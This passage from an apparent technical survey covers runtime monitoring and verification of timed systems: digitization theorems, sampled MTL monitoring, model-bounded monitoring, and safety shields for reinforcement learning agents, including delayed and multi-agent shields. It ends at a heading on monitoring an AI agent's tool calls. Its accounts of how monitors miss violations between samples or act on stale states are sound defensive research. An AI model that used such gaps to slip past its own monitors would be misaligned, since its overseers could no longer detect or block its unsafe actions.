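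Brandt, Kalaycı and colleagues (2017), in *Querying Log Data with Metric Temporal Logic*, had to choose between the two semantics for gas turbines made by Siemens. Siemens engineers look for "active power trips", in which a turbine produces more than 1.5 MW for at least 10 seconds and then, at most 3 seconds later, drops below 0.15 MW for at least a minute. The sensors report at irregular intervals, and one excerpt from the data has readings at seconds 48, 49 and 52.

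A formula that counts steps could require low power at each of the last 60 readings, but these span a minute only if a reading arrives every second. A pointwise MTL formula does not depend on the number of readings, but a trip can begin or end between two of them. Brandt and colleagues therefore use the continuous semantics and store each fact with the interval over which it holds. The sensors record a new value only when it differs from the previous one by a fixed margin, so the absence of a reading is also informative.

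### Checking at whole-number times

Many verification tools allow events only at whole-number times. *What good are digital clocks?* (Henzinger, Manna and Pnueli, 1992) gives a theorem about rounding that shows what a check with such a tool proves about a system whose state can change at any moment. *A Note on Digitization of Real-Time Models and Logics* (Misra, 2018) summarises the theorem.

Rounding a run uses a threshold ε between 0 and 1. Each timestamp whose fractional part is at most ε goes down to the nearest whole number, and every other timestamp goes up. Events at 0.3 and 0.7 both move to 0 if ε is 0.8, to 0 and 1 if ε is 0.5, and both to 1 if ε is 0.1. Rounding never reverses the order of two events, but it can make them simultaneous.

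Let [η]_ε be the run η rounded with threshold ε, let S be the set of runs a system can produce, and let φ be the set of runs that obey a rule. The theorem has two conditions:

- S is closed under digitization: if η ∈ S, then [η]_ε ∈ S for every ε.
- φ is closed under inverse digitization: if [η]_ε ∈ φ for every ε, then η ∈ φ.

If both hold, every run of the system obeys the rule if and only if every run with whole-number timestamps does.

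If every run of the system obeys the rule, so do the runs with whole-number timestamps, because they are among the system's runs. Conversely, suppose the runs with whole-number timestamps all obey the rule, and take any run η of the system. By the first condition, the system can also produce all of η's roundings. These have whole-number timestamps, so they obey the rule. By the second condition, η then obeys it too.

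The rule that no b may occur strictly between 0 and 1 seconds after an a cannot be violated when events occur only at whole-number times, because no whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1. In real time, a run with a at 0 and b at 0.5 violates it. The second condition fails because rounding moves b to either 0 or 1, and both are allowed.

*Digitisation and Full Abstraction for Dense-Time Model Checking* (Ouaknine, 2002) shows that the second condition is necessary. For any rule that does not meet it, some system that is closed under digitization passes the check at whole-number times but fails in real time. For the rule about a and b, one such system always performs a at time 0 and performs b at time 0, 0.5 or 1.

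An engineer can repair this rule in two ways. The first is to also forbid b at the same moment as a. Rounding with a high enough threshold then moves b from 0.5 to 0, where it violates the rule. The second is to measure time in half-seconds, so that the rule forbids b strictly between 0 and 2 units after a. A system that can perform b half a second after a then fails the check. So does a system that can perform b only 0.1 seconds after a, because at least one rounding puts b exactly one unit after a.

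A finer time unit doesn't help with every rule. In a counterexample by Ouaknine, a system may perform the same action up to three times, but if it performs it three times, at least two of the occurrences must be simultaneous. A run with the action at times 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 breaks this rule. However these times are rounded, each becomes 0 or 1, so at least two coincide and the rounded run complies. With a smaller unit, the same happens to three events that are closer together.

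Many systems and rules meet the conditions. According to Misra, the first condition holds for any timed automaton (a finite automaton with clocks) whose time limits all include their endpoints, as in "at most 5" rather than "less than 5". The second holds for every rule that concerns only the order of events.

Ouaknine applies this to a railway crossing. A train needs at least 60 seconds to reach the crossing after a sensor detects it and another 20 to pass, while a car needs 10 seconds to cross. The rule that no crash occurs doesn't mention time, so checking it at whole seconds also proved that it holds in continuous time.

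However, the conditions can be hard to check. Ouaknine and Worrell prove in *Revisiting Digitization, Robustness, and Decidability for Timed Automata* that a program can decide whether a timed automaton is closed under digitization, but no program can decide in every case whether one is closed under inverse digitization. An engineer who writes a rule as a timed automaton therefore has no general way to test whether the theorem applies.

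The theorem's guarantee is also weaker for a runtime monitor than for a verification tool. A verification tool checks every rounding of every run, while a monitor whose clock counts whole seconds receives one run, rounded with one threshold. Suppose q must follow p within 3 seconds, but p occurs at 0.1 and q at 3.5, which is 0.4 seconds too late. A clock that rounds down gives the times 0 and 3, so the monitor misses the violation, even though the 3-second rule meets the second condition. That condition guarantees only that some threshold reveals the violation. A threshold of 0.3, for instance, gives 0 and 4.

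The first condition, applied to the rule instead of the system, determines whether rounding can cause a false alarm. If every rounding of a compliant run also complies, no rounding threshold causes one. Misra lists rules with a response deadline among those that meet both conditions, but a counterexample in Furia and Rossi's *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic* (2010) shows that this depends on whether the deadline includes its endpoint. If q must follow p in less than 1 second, a run with p at 0 seconds and q at 0.5 seconds complies. Rounding up moves q to 1 second, which is too late. If the deadline were "at most 1 second", the rounded run would comply.

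### Sampling facts that switch on and off

Rounding only changes when an event is recorded, whereas sampling can miss the event entirely. A monitor that samples a lock once a second can read "locked" every time and miss a whole unlocked period between samples. Furia and Rossi therefore require each label to stay the same for at least δ, the time between samples. This applies to the label as a whole, so two facts may change at the same moment or at least δ apart. Every stretch of constant labels then contains at least one sample. The vehicle in the forbidden strip meets this condition only if the monitor samples it at least once every 0.075 seconds.

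Even when sampling misses no state, it doesn't show exactly when each one began or ended. If a reading is false at second 3 and true at second 4, the change happened sometime in between. Furia and Rossi account for this by changing the time limits in the formula. Their method covers formulas without nested temporal operators, apart from an outer "always".

Suppose that whenever an alarm is on, a valve must be open at some time within the next 5 seconds. The formula is G(alarm → F_[0,5] open), and the monitor samples both facts every second. It can run two tests on the samples:

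| Finding in the samples | Verdict |
|---|---|
| after some alarm reading, no reading from 0 to 5 seconds later shows an open valve | violation |
| after every alarm reading, some reading from 1 to 4 seconds later shows an open valve | compliance |
| neither | unknown |

The first test uses the original limits. If the valve had been open at any time in those 5 seconds, it would have stayed open long enough for a reading within the same period, so the violation is certain.

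The second test shortens the period by one second at each end. An alarm may have started almost a second before its first reading. If the valve is first open in the reading 5 seconds after the alarm's first reading, the real delay could be between 4 and 6 seconds, so the monitor cannot give a verdict. If the valve is already open in the reading at 4 seconds, the delay was at most 5 seconds. These extra seconds serve the same purpose as the extra metres around the strip.

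Rules that require a fact to hold throughout a period need the opposite adjustment. To prove that p holds from 3 to 4 seconds after q, the monitor has to find p in every reading from 2 to 5 seconds after q.

The stricter test can fail no matter how often the system is sampled. For example, the rule G(p → F_[1,1] p) requires that whenever p holds, it holds again exactly one second later. The test shortens the period in which p must hold again, but that period is a single moment, so nothing is left and the test passes only if p never holds. The engineer can avoid this by writing the rule as G(p → G_[1,1] p), which is equivalent because the period contains only one moment. The stricter test then requires p at all readings from one sample before that moment to one sample after it, which is possible.

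Furia and Rossi developed the method to check designs, and it gives no guarantee for behaviour that changes faster than the sampling period. Furia, Pradella and Rossi (2007, *Dense-Time MTL Verification Through Sampling*) had earlier experimented with models of a reservoir and a coffee machine. They found that inconclusive results were not often an obstacle in practice, and that other limits, such as the size of the models the tools could handle, mattered more.

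The sampling theorem, familiar from digital audio, allows exact reconstruction of a signal from samples taken at more than twice its highest frequency. It doesn't apply to a fact that switches between true and false, because an abrupt switch contains arbitrarily high frequencies.

### Circuits for which no time step is small enough

Rounding or sampling can make two events simultaneous. One possible remedy is a time step small enough to keep all events apart. In *On Discretization of Delays in Timed Automata and Digital Circuits* (1998), Asarin, Maler and Pnueli asked whether such a step always exists. They studied circuits in which each gate responds to its input after a delay known only to lie within some interval.

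For circuits without feedback whose inputs change only once, a small enough time step always exists. Suppose three gates react to the same input at different times, each 1 to 2 time units after it changes. With a step of 1, they can react only at times 1 and 2, so at least two reactions coincide. A step of 1/2 keeps them apart, at 1, 1.5 and 2. In general, if a circuit can produce at most n events, a step of 1/M is small enough for any whole number M greater than n.

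Feedback can make this impossible. In an example from Asarin and colleagues, three gates each feed their inverted output back into themselves, so they switch on and off forever. Gate A waits 1 to 2 time units between switches, while B and C each wait 2 to 3. In one possible behaviour, A switches first in every round, followed by B then C in odd-numbered rounds and C then B in even-numbered rounds.

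A switches again after at most 2 units and the others after at least 2, so neither B nor C can reduce its delay behind A. For B and C to change places, the gate that was ahead has to fall behind the other, by at least δ if time advances in fixed steps of δ. The longer of the two delays therefore grows by at least δ in every round. But both gates must switch before A switches again, which happens at most 2 units after its previous switch. With a step of 0.1, the pattern becomes impossible in fewer than 20 rounds, and a smaller step only delays this. In continuous time the pattern can continue forever, because each increase can be half the previous one, which keeps the total below 2.

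If distinct events may share a timestamp, a time step of one unit is enough for every circuit whose delay intervals include their endpoints. The trace is still a sequence, so it keeps the order of events with equal timestamps, and a tool can correctly check rules about order. For the same reason, Ouaknine and Worrell remark that digitization makes little sense in a model of time that forbids simultaneous events.

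Asarin and colleagues conclude that discrete time is good enough for most reasonable practical purposes. Their result confirmed, for example, that an earlier check of a buffer circuit with up to 55 clocks, which used only whole-number times, was also valid in real time. This is good evidence for using discrete time to check designs, where the tool constructs the sequence of events itself. But if a monitor receives only a set of events for each tick, the order of those events is lost, as with the payments that share an instant.

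### Controllers that react to events or to a clock

A proof about a continuous system can also fail in practice because of how its model describes the controller. André Platzer, who develops methods for proving hybrid systems safe, explains this with a game of ping-pong in which a paddle has to keep a ball that moves up and down from rising too high. In the version here, the limit is 5 m and the paddle can reach the ball between 4 and 5 m.

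In an event-triggered model, the controller acts exactly when an event occurs. When the ball reaches 5 m, the controller must hit it downwards before any more time can pass, so we can prove that the ball never rises above 5 m, whatever its speed.

A real controller is time-triggered, meaning it reads the ball's height at intervals. Suppose it does so every 0.1 seconds, and at one reading the ball is at 3.9 m, still below the paddle's range, and rising at 12 m/s. By the next reading, the ball is at about 5.05 m and has passed through the whole range. With a faster clock, the ball must move faster to cross the range between readings, but a fast enough ball can do so at any clock rate. No clocked controller can therefore guarantee the property proved for the event-triggered model.

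The model describes the ball correctly, but it assumes that the controller detects the event with no delay, much as the synchrony hypothesis assumes that a reaction takes no time. For the synchrony hypothesis, engineers can check that each reaction finishes before the next input. The event-triggered model has no such condition to check because it contains no clock.

A time-triggered model includes the clock, so the controller has to predict. If the ball is at height x and rising at speed v, and gravity slows it by g = 9.8 m/s every second, its height after a time t is x + vt − gt²/2. An obvious rule is to hit the ball whenever this height will exceed 5 m at the next reading, so when

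x + vΔ − gΔ²/2 > 5.

This rule is not enough. Suppose the controller reads the height only once per second, and the ball is at 4 m and rising at 5 m/s. One second later it will be at 4.1 m, so the controller does nothing. In between, the ball reaches 4 + 5²/(2 × 9.8), or about 5.3 m. It exceeds the limit and comes back before the next reading, like the vehicle that dips into the strip. If the ball will turn around before the next reading, which happens when v < gΔ, the controller also has to check its highest point:

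x + v²/(2g) > 5.

Because the paddle can reach only 1 m of the ball's path, the ball must also travel no more than 1 m between readings. With readings every 0.1 seconds, this limits its speed to 10 m/s. The event-triggered proof doesn't reveal this requirement, but a time-triggered proof fails without it, so the engineer knows to limit the speed or use a faster clock. A shield that can correct a learning agent only at clock ticks has to make the same kind of prediction.

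The same distinction applies to monitors. A monitor that reports the ball "as soon as it rises above 5 m" is event-triggered, and it can exist outside a model only if a sensor at that height, such as a light barrier, detects every crossing. A light barrier along the edge of the forbidden strip would likewise detect every vehicle that crosses it, regardless of speed.

### Using a model to fill the gaps

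The limit K is a very simple model of a system. It allows a vehicle near the strip to turn sideways at 20 m/s and return within a tenth of a second, which no vehicle can do. With a more realistic model, the monitor can rule out more of these impossible behaviours and raise fewer false alarms.

Waga, André and Hasuo call this approach model-bounded monitoring. The monitor receives the samples and a rough model of the system, written as a linear hybrid automaton. Such an automaton has several modes, each with linear limits on how fast each quantity can change. The monitor searches for a behaviour that fits the model, passes through all the samples and violates the rule. If there is none, the system complied, provided that the model covers everything the system can do.

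Suppose two neighbouring samples, 0.1 seconds apart, both place a vehicle 0.6 m from the strip, which runs parallel to the road. The minimum possible distance depends on how fast the vehicle can move sideways:

| Model | Highest sideways speed | Closest possible distance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| limit on total speed only | 20 m/s | below 0 | possible violation |
| vehicle may be swerving | 8 m/s | 0.2 m | compliance |
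| vehicle is keeping its lane | 2 m/s | 0.5 m | compliance |

The alarm in the first row is false if the vehicle stayed on its course. A model with two modes, "keeping its lane" and "swerving", removes it even if the monitor doesn't know which mode the vehicle was in, because the vehicle is still 0.2 m away in the worst case.

A model can also help confirm a suspected violation. If the strip runs across the whole road and a vehicle is in front of it at one sample and behind it at the next, the vehicle must have crossed it, because vehicles move continuously. The monitor in the opening example misses a quarter of crossings only because it checks each sample separately. If it compared neighbouring samples, it would detect every complete crossing without a margin or extra false alarms. It would still need a margin to detect vehicles that enter the strip and return to the same side.

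If the model allows too much, false alarms return, and if it allows too little, the monitor misses violations. For example, a vehicle that skids on ice may move sideways at 15 m/s, so it could have entered the strip between those two samples even though the swerving model rules this out. The samples sometimes reveal such a mistake. If the vehicle is 1.2 m closer to the strip at one sample than at the one before, it moved sideways at an average of 12 m/s, which the swerving model doesn't allow. The monitor should then report that its model is wrong instead of giving a verdict on the rule. But if the vehicle skids out and back between two samples, the readings look normal and don't reveal the error.

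## Shields in reinforcement learning

An enforcer that has a model of the system can block an action before it does harm. This is useful in reinforcement learning, where an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, which leads to a new state and a numerical reward. The agent learns a way of choosing actions, called a policy, by trial and error, aiming to earn as much reward as possible over time.

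An agent that learns this way has to try harmful actions to find out that they are harmful. Penalties make violations rarer but don't rule them out. A shield restricts or replaces the agent's actions, which prevents violations if the shield's model of the environment is right.

### How to compute a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to keep the heater's energy use low. With the valve open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and 0 to 1 litres per second flow out at any time. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear on the valve, the agent must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. With one step per second, the rule for closing the valve is

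G((open ∧ X close) → (X X close ∧ X X X close)).

The construction has four stages:

1. An engineer writes an abstraction of the environment, a finite automaton that describes which labels can follow which actions. For the tank, it specifies how fast the level can rise and fall. It leaves out the heater, whose energy use the agent has to learn.
2. A program translates the rule into a second automaton, which moves to an error state when the agent breaks the rule.
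3. The program combines both automata into a safety game. A game state g consists of one state from each automaton. In every round, the environment picks a label l, the agent picks an action a, and the game moves to δ(g, l, a). The agent loses if the rule automaton reaches its error state.
4. The program computes the winning region W, the set of game states from which the agent can avoid the error forever, whatever the environment does. It starts with all error-free game states. It then removes every state in which the environment can pick a label that leaves the agent no action leading to a remaining state, and repeats this until nothing changes.

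In game state g with label l, the shield allows the actions

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}.

The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve has to stay open for three seconds once opened. Up to 6 litres can flow in during that time while nothing flows out, so a tank with 94 litres could fill up. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3.

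The shield blocks an action only if the abstraction allows some behaviour that would then make a violation unavoidable. Because this test is based on the worst case, the shield also blocks actions that would not have led to a violation. If the abstraction is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Alshiekh and colleagues count every game state that contradicts the abstraction as a win for the agent, so if the tank springs a leak and loses 5 litres a second, the shield stops restricting the agent altogether.

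Each step of the trace pairs an action a_t with the label f(s_t), where f is the labelling function and s_t is the state before the action, so the automata follow the pre-state rule, q_{t+1} = δ(q_t, f(s_t), a_t). If an action makes the tank overflow, the overflow first appears in the label of the next step, when it is too late to block the action. The shield still prevents the overflow because it uses the abstraction to predict which labels can come next. Any game state in which the environment could pick the label "overflow" lies outside W, so the shield forbids every action that leads to such a state.

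An ordinary monitor reading the same trace makes no such prediction, so it misses an overflow in the last state, which has no label. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of label for groups of agents. They say in a footnote that they intentionally omit the last state's label so that every label has a matching action.

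Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, learn the abstraction from the agent's experience instead of asking an engineer for it. Their model outputs a label on each transition, but in their version of the water tank, that label depends only on the level before the transition. The transition that fills the tank to 100 litres is labelled "safe", and "high" appears one step later. A label on a transition therefore doesn't necessarily describe the result of the action.

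### Where the shield sits and when it reads the state

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In pre-shielding, it gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. In post-shielding, the agent chooses freely, and the shield replaces the action if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues use the state before the action in both cases, so the names do not correspond to pre-state and post-state labels.

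For example, suppose a robot moves along a row of four cells, A, B, C and D, and can move left, move right or stay at each step. D is a pit that the robot must never enter. C is icy, so a robot on C slides into D whatever it does. The winning region is therefore A and B, so a correct shield forbids moving right from B.

The robot starts on A, moves to B and then tries to move right again. The table shows what happens if the shield reads the robot's current cell or reads it one step late.

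| | Shield reads the current cell, B | Shield reads the previous cell, A |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-shielding | offers "left" and "stay", so the robot stays off the ice | offers all three actions, so the robot can enter C |
| Post-shielding | replaces "right" with "stay" | lets "right" pass, so the robot enters C |

When the robot reaches C, it has not yet broken the rule, but no safe action remains. At the next step the late shield reads B and forbids "right", while the robot slides into the pit. The late label causes the failure in both rows, and moving the shield to the other side of the agent doesn't help.

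Even an enforcer that reads the state on time can act too late. In *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) note that enforcers for conventional systems usually intervene only when the trace is about to violate the rule, which can be too late for a learning agent. Such an enforcer would let the robot move from B to C because C is not the pit, whereas a shield forbids the move because C is outside the winning region.

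The shield's position affects how the agent learns. With post-shielding, the agent needs no information about the shield, so an engineer can add one to a fully trained agent. If the shield is active during training, however, the engineer has to choose the reward for each action that the shield replaces. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalizing the agent or giving it the reward that the replacement action earned. The agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions under the second option, but both options require the shield to stay in place after training.

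In one experiment, a robot had to avoid walls and a moving opponent in a 15 × 9 grid. In the only version that found the best path, the agent ranked three actions at each step, the shield carried out the highest-ranked safe one, and the agent received no penalty for unsafe suggestions. In a simulated driving task, an unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded one never crashed.

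### Shields for hybrid systems

The water tank's game has few states, but a hybrid system has infinitely many. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, compute shields for such systems by simulation. In one of their examples, a player has to keep a ball bouncing. Every 0.1 seconds, the player decides whether to hit the ball, but a hit is possible only when the ball is at least 4 m high. The ball counts as dead if it is at most 1 cm above the ground and moving at no more than 1 m/s.

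The method divides all combinations of height and speed into small squares. For each square and each action, it simulates one control period from evenly spaced starting points in the square and records the squares where the simulations end. When the outcome is random, it can use the worst case, such as the bounce that loses the most speed. The squares and recorded transitions form a finite safety game that standard algorithms can solve.

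The simulations may miss a transition that starts between two of the chosen points, so the shields have no strict guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues tested the shields with an agent that acted at random for a million episodes, because a trained agent might rarely challenge them.

| Side of a square | Method | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 × 2 starting points | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
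| 0.02 | 4 × 4 starting points | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 4 × 4 starting points | 19 min | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | exhaustive analysis | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

For the shields without an unsafe run, the probability of safety was at least 99.9999%, with 99% confidence. The exhaustive analysis used a tool that computes a set containing every state the ball can reach, so it cannot miss a transition.

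Even that guarantee applies only to the moments when the player chooses an action. Brorholt and colleagues call a run safe if every state in the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, … is safe. These states are one control period apart. The simulations record where the ball ends up after 0.1 seconds but not where it was in between.

This gap is harmless for the bouncing ball. A ball that is dead between two decisions has too little energy to rise more than about 6 cm, so the player can never hit it again and the monitor will detect the dead ball at a later decision. With an upper limit on height, however, the ball could exceed the limit and fall back below it between two decisions, as the ping-pong example showed.

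An engineer can close the gap by recording each violation permanently in the state. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) models a convoy in which two cars that touch become "damaged" and stop. As long as the simulation detects the contact, the crash is still visible at the next decision.

The 2023 paper also compares agents with and without shields, but it uses "pre-shielding" and "post-shielding" more narrowly than Alshiekh and colleagues do. A pre-shield is active during training, whereas engineers add a post-shield only after training. The comparison therefore shows the effect of training with a shield as well as the effect of the shield's position.

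In one experiment, a car had to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. Several safe actions were often available when a post-shield intervened, so Brorholt and colleagues tried four ways to choose among them. Lower costs are better.

| Agent | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Post-shield, random safe action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Post-shield, chosen to minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
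| Post-shield, chosen to minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Post-shield, the agent's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Pre-shield | 6,912 | – |

The pre-shielded agent's cost was 39% lower than the first post-shielded agent's. The pre-shielded agent had learned the best strategy available under the shield, while the others had learned strategies that relied partly on actions the shield later took away.

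Across the experiments, unshielded agents had the lowest costs when the penalty for violations was small, but broke the safety rules. Larger penalties made violations rarer without eliminating them. In the ball example, an unshielded agent needed only about 48 hits in 120 seconds, but its strategy was unsafe even though the cost function weighted a dead ball as heavily as 1,000 hits.

The group has since built the method into a tool, which *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes. The tool accepts models from Uppaal, a widely used program for verifying timed systems, and a separate algorithm compresses the shields so they fit on small embedded devices. The tool does not yet sample random behaviour systematically, so an unlikely but dangerous outcome may be missing from the game.

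### When the world moves while the agent chooses

The shields so far assume that the environment waits for the agent. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Ramstedt and Pal (2019) call this turn-based interaction and contrast it with real-time interaction, in which the agent takes exactly one step to choose an action while the world continues to change:

- turn-based: the agent chooses a_t from s_t, and the environment then moves from s_t to s_{t+1} under a_t.
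- real-time: the environment moves from s_t to s_{t+1} under a_t, and meanwhile the agent chooses a_{t+1} from s_t and a_t.

In real time, the agent chooses action a_{t+1} from state s_t but carries it out in s_{t+1}. A shield that checks the action against s_t therefore uses a state that is one step old, as in the right-hand column of the robot table. A rule such as "enter only if the cell is free" also becomes ambiguous, as it did when Alice and Bob wanted the same square.

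Ramstedt and Pal prove that any real-time problem is equivalent to a turn-based one with a constant delay of one step, in which the state also includes the action already under way. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard learning algorithm, performed worse when they switched its environments from turn-based to real-time interaction. An algorithm they designed for real-time interaction did better than Soft Actor-Critic in both settings.

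The same issue arises for language models that reason before they act. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) explains that the usual training environment stands still while the model reasons, which works well for coding and most computer use. A real-time environment keeps changing, and an action applies to the state at the moment the model produces that action. The delay depends on how long the model reasons, so a shield needs an upper limit on that time.

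*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) describes how to build shields for a known maximum delay of δ steps. The shield receives the state from δ steps ago and stores the δ actions taken since then. It allows a new action only if the system stays safe whatever may have happened in the meantime.

Suppose a move in the row of four cells sometimes fails and leaves the robot where it was. With a delay of one step, the shield's latest reading is A and the action since then is "right", so the robot may be on A or B. Another "right" would be safe from A but would lead onto the ice from B, so the shield has to forbid it. If the robot is still on A, the shield has blocked a harmless action. If moves never failed, the shield could infer that the robot is on B, and the delay would not make it block harmless actions.

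To compute the shield, a program solves the game without delay, then with a delay of one step, then two, and so on. If the agent cannot stay safe from a state under a short delay, it cannot under a longer one either, so the program discards that state before increasing the delay. This makes the computation manageable in practice, although the worst-case time still grows exponentially with the delay.

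When the shield has to replace an action, it considers every state the system might now be in. One version picks the action with the highest average "robustness", the number of steps from a state to the nearest unsafe one. Another uses "controllability", the longest delay under which the agent could still stay safe.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues measured the effect of delay in a grid where a robot collects treasures and must never collide with a child who is chasing it. The table gives averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps for the version that uses robustness.

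| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures collected | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Actions replaced by the shield | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |

A delay of three steps increased the number of replaced actions by 34% and reduced the number of treasures by 37%. The version that uses controllability gave similar results.

They also tested the shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, with steps of half a second. Their model assumes that a pedestrian can walk 1 m per step in any direction. With a three-step delay, the pedestrian may be 3 m from the last observed position, so the car has to brake earlier. Computing this shield took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a three-step delay. The car never broke the safety rule in these tests, although rounding in the model occasionally left the shield with no allowed action.

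If an observation takes longer than δ steps to arrive, the guarantee no longer applies. A shield also adds its own delay if it computes which actions are safe while the system runs. Könighofer and colleagues describe one such method with no upper limit on its computing time, and recommend it only where the agent can wait without causing harm. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) extends the delay construction to shields that remember fewer than δ actions, which is useful for devices with little memory.

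### Two robots that swap places

When several agents move at once, a monitor that reads only state labels can miss a collision, even if every observation arrives on time. Suppose two robots stand in cells 1 and 2 of a narrow corridor. In the same step, the left robot moves right and the right robot moves left. They crash head-on, but the recorded states place them in cells 1 and 2 before the step and in cells 2 and 1 after it. Both states satisfy the rule "never in the same cell", so the monitor reports no violation.

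A transition label can catch it. Let x and y be the two robots' positions before the step, and x′ and y′ their positions after it. The rule then requires at every step that

x′ ≠ y′ ∧ ¬(x′ = y ∧ y′ = x).

The first part forbids sharing a cell, and the second forbids swapping cells. If robots can move diagonally, the rule needs another condition, because two robots can cross in the middle of a 2 × 2 block without sharing or swapping cells. A swap is the discrete version of the vehicle's crossing of a forbidden strip between two samples.

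ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, write a collision rule that covers the swap without using the later state. Their labels contain the distance d between two robots before the step, together with both robots' actions. The rule forbids d = 0. If the first robot is directly to the left of the second, it also forbids three pairs of actions:

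| First robot | Second robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| stays | moves left | same cell |
| moves right | stays | same cell |
| moves right | moves left | swap |

The first two pairs lead to d = 0, so the rule would catch them one step later. The third pair never produces d = 0, so the rule would miss the swap without this entry. The rule uses the two actions in place of the later positions, which works as long as every move succeeds. If a robot's wheels slip, a monitor may report a swap that never happened.

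### One shield for all agents or one for each

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use this rule for a central shield, which checks the combined actions of all agents. If the combination is unsafe, the shield changes the actions of as few agents as possible. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the researchers could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps.

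They therefore also designed factored shields, each responsible for one area, such as a 3 × 3 block of cells. To cross a border between areas, an agent requests to leave one shield and join another. If either shield rejects the request, the agent stays where it is. The first shield must not give the agent's cell to another agent in the same step, because the second shield might reject the request.

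The table compares a learning method called CQ-learning with and without shields on four maps, each with two agents. The figures are averages from evaluation episodes after training.

| Map | Collisions without a shield | Steps without a shield | Steps with a central shield | Steps with factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.40 | 8.66 | 7.03 | 7.31 |
| Pentagon | 0.20 | 10.96 | 12.08 | 13.20 |
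| MIT | 0.90 | 42.93 | 28.38 | 29.96 |
| SUNY | 0.30 | 13.97 | 11.97 | 14.02 |

Agents had no collisions with either kind of shield. The central shield also shortened the routes on three of the four maps. Factored shields led to slightly longer routes than the central shield, partly because agents sometimes have to wait at borders. In two tasks with four agents, factored shields reduced collisions over 20,000 training episodes from about 207 in one task and 14,419 in the other to zero in both.

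Both designs require agents to communicate with a shield that reads several agents' actions before anyone moves. Melcer and colleagues remove this requirement by giving each agent its own shield. The difficulty is that actions can be safe individually but unsafe together. Suppose two robots stand in cells 1 and 3 of a corridor, and cell 2 is free:

| | Right robot stays | Right robot moves left |
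|---|---|---|
| Left robot stays | safe | safe |
| Left robot moves right | safe | crash |

Each robot can safely enter the free cell if the other stays where it is. If both shields allow the move on that basis, the robots may collide. A snapshot check makes the same error when it approves two payments against the same account balance.

Without communication, every combination of individually allowed actions has to be safe. In this example, the shields can let the left robot choose freely and make the right robot stay, or the reverse. Either way, they exclude one of the three safe combinations that a central shield could allow.

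Melcer and colleagues' algorithm starts with a central shield and picks one safe combination of actions for each situation. It then tries to add actions one agent at a time, keeping a new action only if it is safe in combination with everything the other agents may do. Each agent's shield must also be able to compute its own next state without knowing which actions the others took. In effect, allowing more actions for one agent can restrict what the others may do.

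Melcer (2024) reports no collisions during training or evaluation in grid worlds with these shields, including a task where the agents have momentum. Without shields, the agents collided thousands of times during training. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the loss of safe combinations by preparing several sets of individual obligations, each of which guarantees the overall rule. The agents then learn which set earns the most reward. In the corridor, one set could give the right of way to the left robot and another to the right robot.

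Melcer and colleagues' method still starts from a central shield, which is often too large to compute. Brorholt and colleagues avoid computing one in their 2024 work on convoys. Each car must stay more than 0 and less than 200 m behind the car in front. A shield for a single car cannot guarantee this, because the car behind might crash into it and bring it to a halt. Each shield's guarantee therefore depends on the cars behind obeying their own shields. The last car needs no such assumption, so the guarantees can be established one car at a time from the back of the convoy to the front. If two cars each relied on the other, the argument would be circular, as it is when an action and an approval justify each other.

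For three cars and a maximum distance reduced to 50 m, computing a central shield took 78 minutes, compared with 3 seconds for the individual shields. At the full maximum distance of 200 m, the central computation was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. An individual shield took 6.5 seconds to compute, and the researchers could reuse it for every controlled car in a convoy of ten.

The shielded cars had no safety violations in the evaluation, but they stayed farther apart than the best unshielded ones. Their lowest cost, based on the distances between cars, was 26,435, compared with 16,854 for the best unshielded policy, which achieved its lower cost by keeping the cars so close together that they risked crashing.

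Brorholt and colleagues chose the assumptions between cars by hand, and they call finding suitable ones "an art". Other assumptions concern what the agents can observe. The original algorithm of Melcer and colleagues works only if every agent can determine the current label, which is rarely possible when robots have different sensors. In *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024), Melcer, Amato and Tripakis extend the approach to agents that observe different information. Their *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* covers tasks that come without a model or safety rule, but it assumes that every agent can observe the full state.

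## Where a monitor reads an AI agent's tool call

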